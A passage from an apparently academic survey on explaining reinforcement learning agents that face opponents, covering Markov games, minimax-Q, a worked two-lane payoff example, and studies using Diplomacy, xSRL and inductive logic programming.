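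## What changes when the agent faces an opponent

In chess and the 9-4-4 game, a second player tries to make the agent lose, while Cliffworld and Lunar Lander have no opponent. The table shows which of the main environments have an opponent and how researchers checked the explanations in each.

| Environment | Opponent | Exact values to check against | How the display shows value gaps | Who judged the explanations |
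|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffworld | None | Yes | Bars for each reward part | Researchers |
| Lunar Lander, Cart Pole | None | No, simulator runs instead | Bars for reward parts or predicted consequences | Researchers |
| Taxi | None | Yes | Event probabilities at each step | Researchers |
| MiniGrid | None | Possible in small rooms | Average Q-values or a sentence | 81 and 280 people |
| Cheese maze, Sokoban | None | Not used | Not shown | Researchers |
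| Pac-Man | Ghosts that follow rules | No | Choice of video clips | Groups of 40 to 159 people |
| Highway | Other traffic | No | Reward bars for five actions | 127 people |
| Four Towers | Enemy objects but no second player | No | 24 reward bars | 124 students |
| Tug of War | Second player | No | Bars for predictions, or a search tree | Developers, then groups of 11 to 65 people |
| 9-4-4 game | Second player | No, a tournament ranking instead | Charts of a score for every square | Groups of 10 to 86 people |
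| Chess | Second player | No, engine estimates instead | Saliency maps based on Q-values | Chess players |

No row in the table has both a second player and exact values, partly because games like chess have too many positions to list. But an opponent would make exact values difficult even on a tiny board, because every Q-value depends on what the opponent will do.

### The opponent inside the Q-value

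Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning can't represent a second agent that adapts. It assumes fixed rules for how one state leads to the next, so any other agent's behaviour has to be part of those rules. Pac-Man's ghosts and the cars in the driving grid fit this assumption, and so does an opponent whose policy never changes. If an opponent defends one side of a map 70% of the time, the agent can treat the defence as a random event, like ice that makes a car slide. Q-learning then works as usual. Every Q-value it learns depends on that 70%, but a display of the Q-values doesn't show it.

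*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examines an agent that plays Pong, a simple table tennis video game, against a fixed program. The agent learned to beat the program over 95% of the time, often with a shot it couldn't return. The researchers first thought that the agent was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. In saliency maps, however, the agent appeared sensitive to little besides the position of its own paddle as the ball approached, and not even to the ball. The researchers concluded that it was probably exploiting the predictability of the game.

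Saliency maps can only suggest such a hypothesis, as Atrey and colleagues argued, but this one would be easy to test by having the agent play a less predictable opponent. Both explanations fit the same winning shots and differ only in their predictions for play against a new opponent.

### Markov games

A Markov game extends the usual model to several players. It has a set of states, and each player has a set of actions and a reward. The next state depends on the current state and on everyone's actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent loses whatever the agent gains, so the game needs only a single reward, which the agent tries to maximize and the opponent tries to minimize. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) notes that if the opponent has only one possible action, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem.

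Q-values now need the opponent's action as well as the agent's:

Q(s, a, o) = R(s, a, o) + γ Σ T(s, a, o, s′) V(s′)

Here o is the opponent's action, R is the immediate reward, and T is the probability of reaching the new state s′. The sum covers all possible new states. V is the value of a state when both players play as well as possible:

V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, o)

The agent chooses the probabilities π(a) of its actions to get the best result against the opponent's most damaging reply. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy.

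An agent with no opponent always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in a Markov game the optimal policy may have to be random. Littman's example is rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can consistently beat any predictable player, so the best policy is to choose each option with probability one third. The need for randomness arises when players choose at the same time, so it may apply to Tug of War, where players buy simultaneously. When players take turns and see each other's moves, as in chess or the 9-4-4 game, a deterministic policy is enough.

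### Attack top or bottom?

One round of a much simpler two-lane game shows how this affects an explanation. The agent attacks one lane and the opponent defends one, each without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs to the agent, invented for this example, are as follows.

| | Opponent defends top | Opponent defends bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attacks top | 0 | 10 |
| Agent attacks bottom | 6 | 2 |

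If the opponent defends the bottom lane with probability q, the agent's Q-values are

Q(top) = 10q

Q(bottom) = 2q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 4q

The value gap in favour of attacking top is therefore 14q − 6.

| Chance that the opponent defends bottom | Value of attacking top | Value of attacking bottom | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 3/7 | 30/7 | 30/7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 5.2 | −3.2 |

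Against the first opponent, a correct explanation is that the agent attacks top because the opponent usually leaves it undefended. The agent should instead attack bottom against the last opponent, which usually leaves bottom undefended, even though the map, actions and payoffs are the same.

The middle row shows the equilibrium, where both attacks are worth 30/7, or about 4.29, and the value gap is zero. In a single-agent task, a zero gap would mean the choice didn't matter. Against an opponent, the agent still has to choose the attacks in the right proportions, because an opponent that notices a pattern can exploit it.

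| Agent's policy | Payoff if the opponent defends top | Payoff if the opponent defends bottom | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always top | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Always bottom | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Each half the time | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Top 2/7, bottom 5/7 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 |

To find the last policy, let p be the probability of attacking top. The opponent gains nothing by switching lanes when 10p + 2(1 − p) = 6(1 − p), which gives p = 2/7. The agent should attack top and bottom in the ratio 2 to 5, because any other ratio would give the opponent a better choice. The agent's own value gap is zero, so it can't explain this ratio.

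This is a problem for methods that rely on value gaps. HIGHLIGHTS would give this decision an importance score of zero and leave it out of a summary, although a predictable agent could lose its entire guaranteed payoff here. A reward difference explanation could show several bars that cancel out, but not why the agent should choose bottom with probability 5/7.

A search tree like the one in Tug of War has a different problem. The tree models the opponent as able to reply to each purchase, so a search would compare the worst results, 0 for top and 2 for bottom, and always choose bottom. The tree would record that calculation faithfully, but it wouldn't show that an unpredictable agent could guarantee more than twice as much.

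### Which values count as correct?

In Cliffworld, Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every action once they had fixed the agent's policy. In a game, they would also have to fix the opponent's policy. The correct values could be those against the opponent from training, those against the opponent the agent faces now, or those at equilibrium. In the two-lane game, a display showing 7 and 3.2 could be exactly right for the training opponent but wrong for the current opponent and at equilibrium.

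Usefully, the equilibrium doesn't depend on a particular opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related measure called exploitability, which is how far a policy falls short of the equilibrium value against the opponent best suited to beat it. Exploitability is 4.29 for always attacking top, 2.29 for always attacking bottom, and 1.29 for choosing each lane half the time.

Equilibrium values can still be a poor guide to a real game. *Efficient Use of heuristics for accelerating XCS-based Policy Learning in Markov Games* (2020) argues that methods based on them assume an opponent who always plays optimally, which makes the agent conservative. Against an opponent that defends bottom 70% of the time, the equilibrium policy still earns 4.29, while always attacking top earns 7. An explanation for someone preparing to face that opponent should use the 70% rate rather than assume optimal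 play.

Littman used a game of soccer on a four-by-five grid to show how much the choice of opponent can matter. Two players each move one square at a time or stand still, and if the player with the ball tries to enter the other's square, the other player gets the ball. The players' positions and possession of the ball give 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. A computer can find the exact equilibrium values of a game this small by repeatedly updating the two equations above, so having an opponent doesn't in itself rule out an exact check.

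He trained two agents with ordinary Q-learning and two with minimax-Q, a version that learns a value for each pair of actions and uses the equilibrium value of the next state. After a million steps, he stopped their training and tested them against three kinds of opponent. The last kind was a new agent trained to beat the one being tested.

| Agent | Wins against random play | Wins against a hand-written program | Wins against an agent trained to beat it |
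|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against another learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against another learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |

The two Q-learning agents looked slightly better than the others against random play, but never scored against an opponent trained to beat them. Littman attributes this mainly to their lack of randomness, since any predictable attack in this game can be blocked every time. The minimax-Q agents had not fully learned the equilibrium either, because an equilibrium policy should at least break even against any opponent, and theirs did not.

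Reward bars for the first agent might have been faithful and accurate for games against random play, but they would have shown no sign of the 0%.

### Two meanings of "what if"

With an opponent, a contrastive explanation also has to say whether the opponent's behaviour would have changed.

Suppose the agent in the two-lane game always attacks top. The opponent has learned to always defend top, so the agent earns nothing. If the agent attacks bottom once, it earns 6, but if it attacks bottom in every round, the opponent will eventually defend bottom and the agent will earn 2. Both figures are correct answers to "What if it had attacked bottom?" In the corridor, repeating a mistake also changed the result, but the rules stayed the same however often the agent hit the wall.

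*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides the effect of changing an action into a part that comes through other agents' responses and a part that comes through the environment. In one grid-world, a planner tells another agent which object to pick up. Telling it to pick up the green object instead of the pink one has the same total effect as changing the other agent's action directly. But the planner can't move anything itself, so its whole effect comes through the other agent's response. The other agent's action also has an effect through the environment.

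These agents work together, but the same distinction would be useful in a contest. A bar showing damage to a base could be split into the damage if the enemy carried on as before and the damage caused by its change of plan. Calculating the second part requires a model of how the enemy responds, and if that model is wrong, the explanation will be too.

### More states to test and more numbers to show

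An opponent also affects which states the agent reaches. Test states from the agent's own play, like those for Lunar Lander, cover rare situations poorly, and a new opponent can lead the agent into them on purpose. Littman makes a similar point about training, where a strong opponent leads the agent to more of the important states.

A test of an explanation needs states from games against several opponents, preferably including one that has trained against the agent, because adding one more test opponent may not be enough. The second Q-learning agent won 76.3% of its games against the hand-written program because, by luck, it had learned a perfect defence against that program. Littman writes that a slightly different opponent would have reversed the results of the two Q-learning agents.

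An opponent also increases the number of Q-values to display. An agent with two actions needs two Q-values when it acts alone, four when an opponent also has two actions, and eight when a third player does too. If each side in Tug of War can choose among 2,000 purchases, there are four million pairs. Averaging over the opponent's actions reduces the display to one number for each of the agent's actions, but hides how likely each opponent action was assumed to be.

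In the two-lane game, one sentence can avoid both problems: attack top if the opponent defends bottom more than 3/7 of the time, and otherwise attack bottom. This is a counterfactual explanation about the opponent's policy instead of the state of the board. It works here because a single number describes that policy.

Extra information about other agents can also help people. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answered questions about search-and-rescue scenarios with four cooperating agents and four tasks. They did better when explanations included conditions that might be necessary for a task as well as those that certainly were. Simpler explanations, which gave only the certain conditions, could leave out what one agent needed from another. These scenarios had no opponent trying to make the possible conditions fail.

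### Friends and enemies in Diplomacy

In many games, players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) studied such games in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*. One was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers move at the same time. In the version they used, players can't send messages, so they have to judge each other's intentions from their moves.

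Their main explanation shows what an action is worth to every player, not only to the agent. For each simulation, the program:

1. makes the agent take the action under study
2. lets every other player follow its own policy for that turn
3. records each player's reward and the estimated value of its new position

It then averages the results. In one example, Austria attacks Venice while helping Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople. The display shows that the move is hostile to Italy and friendly to Turkey, which would not be visible from a single Q-value for Austria.

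A second display shows whether two players' interests agree. The program simulates many turns without fixing anyone's action and calculates the correlation between the two players' results. A positive correlation suggests that they can gain together. In a two-player zero-sum game, the correlation would always be −1, so the display would be useless.

The researchers had no exact values for Diplomacy, so they treated an estimate from 2,500 simulations as the truth and checked how close estimates from smaller samples came to it. This measures random error but doesn't test whether the simulated players behave like the real ones. For the measure of shared interests, they also asked two human players to name the friendliest and most hostile powers on 30 boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the program's rankings scored between 0.66 and 0.81, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for random rankings.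 The two players' answers matched each other about as closely as the program's rankings matched their answers.

In a study with 23 Diplomacy players, the two displays together made people more willing to choose the better of two strategies in 65% of cases and less willing in 9%. The better strategy was the one with the higher expected value, which the display also showed. The result therefore shows that people followed the explanation, but it is weak evidence that they understood the game. In 36% of cases, people also rated their understanding of how the strategy affected friends and enemies more highly.

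A separate study with 33 people used a three-player game based on the prisoner's dilemma. The language model GPT-4 plays three robbers, who exchange private messages and then accuse or clear one another. After seeing the explanations, people moved towards the message with the higher expected value in 73% of cases.

Orner and colleagues left one of their explanations out of this study because it could mislead. It showed the other players' most probable actions, which the program found by always taking the language model's most likely next words. Some of the resulting outcomes were improbable when the model played with its usual randomness. An explanation that predicts an opponent can therefore mislead even if it describes the agent correctly.

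### An attacker in a navigation task

Another approach is to add an attacker to a single-agent task. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Its explanation uses two values for each action, one for progress on the task and one for the risk of breaking a safety rule. It groups similar states and draws the policy as a graph, with arrows for actions and the two values beside each group.

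The graph first helps the attacker. After 500 episodes, the program finds the states where the agent's risk value is above a threshold. In some of these states, it replaces the agent's action with one from a policy trained to cause safety violations. A developer can compare the graphs with and without the attack, then add a shield that substitutes a safer action whenever the risk is too high.

The graph correctly predicted the agent's action 63.4% of the time without an attack and 42.8% of the time when the program attacked at a 50% rate. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the same explanation method with and without an adversary, and the explanation was less faithful with one. However, the attacker changes the agent's own actions instead of making separate moves, so the graph describes a mixture of two policies. Accuracy was even lower for agents with added safety methods, between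 31.7% and 34.25%, so the adversary can't be the only cause of low accuracy.

The study also had 270 participants, who answered questions about agents under attack, with and without a safety method. They saw the values alone, the graph without the values, or both.

| Explanation | Correct answers about unprotected agents | Correct answers about protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Values alone | 48.14% | 68.88% |
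| Graph alone | 60.37% | 73.7% |
| Graph with values | 60.37% | 77.4% |

Most of the difference came from the graph, and adding the values didn't help with unprotected agents. Shefin and colleagues did not question a separate group about an agent that wasn't under attack, so the study can't show whether the attacker made the explanations harder to use.

### Rules that depend on the other side

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations in a game where both sides learn. The method finds short logical rules that fit an agent's observed actions, such as "move left if the goal is to the west". The paper's measures include activation rate, which is how well these rules match the agent's behaviour, and semantic distance, which is how much two sets of rules disagree about what to do in the same situation.

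The game has two landmarks, one of which is the goal. Two defenders know which one it is and try to stay near it while keeping an adversary away. The adversary doesn't know and has to approach one of them. During training, the activation rate of the adversary's rules for moving up and down fell to zero. The landmarks were often almost level, and the researchers suggest that the defenders had learned to cover both, leaving the adversary to move sideways between them. The adversary's final rules therefore depend partly on the defenders' policy, but someone who read only the rules might think the adversary had a general preference for moving sideways.

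The semantic distance between the two defenders was nearly as large as the distance between a defender and the adversary. The defenders had the same aim but probably covered different landmarks. The distances also kept changing after the agents' scores had levelled off, so an explanation from earlier in training can become out of date even if the score stays the same.

These measures work for agents that act alone, cooperate or compete, so they are useful for comparing testbeds. They don't show whether people understand the rules, because nobody outside the research team judged the rules. The rules can also be very incomplete. In a cooperative warehouse task, the activation rate rose from only about 8% at the start of training to almost 30% at the end.

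### Should a test start without an opponent?

One reason to start with a single agent is that its mistakes are easier to trace. In Cliffworld, researchers could trace HRA's mistake to its gold estimate, but the Tug of War agent's loss of a lane had several possible causes. If a method produces wrong bars in a gridworld with a known solution, its bars are unlikely to be reliable in a game against an opponent.

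Studies with people also need to control what each participant sees. If an opponent responds to every move, two participants can soon be looking at different games. Khanna and colleagues avoided this by showing everyone the same recording. That makes the results comparable, but a recording can't show what would have happened after another move.

Single-agent tests can miss faults that appear only when an opponent adapts, as happened with Littman's Q-learning agents. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) found similar weaknesses in simulated robots that compete in a penalty shoot-out or try to stay standing in a round arena. The researchers kept the trained robots' policies fixed and found opponent policies that could exploit them.

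An explanation can be faithful and help people predict the agent's next move without revealing a fault like this, if it doesn't specify the opponent assumed in calculating its numbers. Researchers can't use a single-agent task to test whether an explanation makes that assumption clear.

Small solvable games avoid much of this conflict. In the two-lane game or Littman's soccer, a researcher can calculate exact values against any fixed opponent and at equilibrium, then compare the explanation with each. The researcher can also use the same game to run a test with an opponent that learns. Studying how people cope with thousands of possible purchases still requires a larger game.

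### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested the same explanation method on people in two versions of a task, one with an adaptive opponent and one without. The closest study is *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which had 90 participants and three scenarios: a contest with an enemy, a search-and-rescue mission and a building task shared with a person.

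The method grew out of an earlier study in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of agents playing StarCraft II. Participants often mentioned a future action that the current one would make possible. For example, one wrote that an agent would train marines straight away so it could attack the enemy. The method therefore combines a neural network that predicts the later action with a decision tree and a causal model. Its explanations describe what the agent is doing, what that will allow it to do next, and what goal this serves.

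Participants predicted the agent's actions and rated the explanations. The paper reports better results than with two older methods across the three scenarios, so the benefit was not limited to one kind of task. But the scenarios differed in their goals and in the person's role as well as in whether there was an enemy, so any of these could explain a difference in accuracy between them. To measure the effect of the opponent alone, an experiment would have to keep the map, display and questions the same and replace a defender that follows fixed rules with one that learns.
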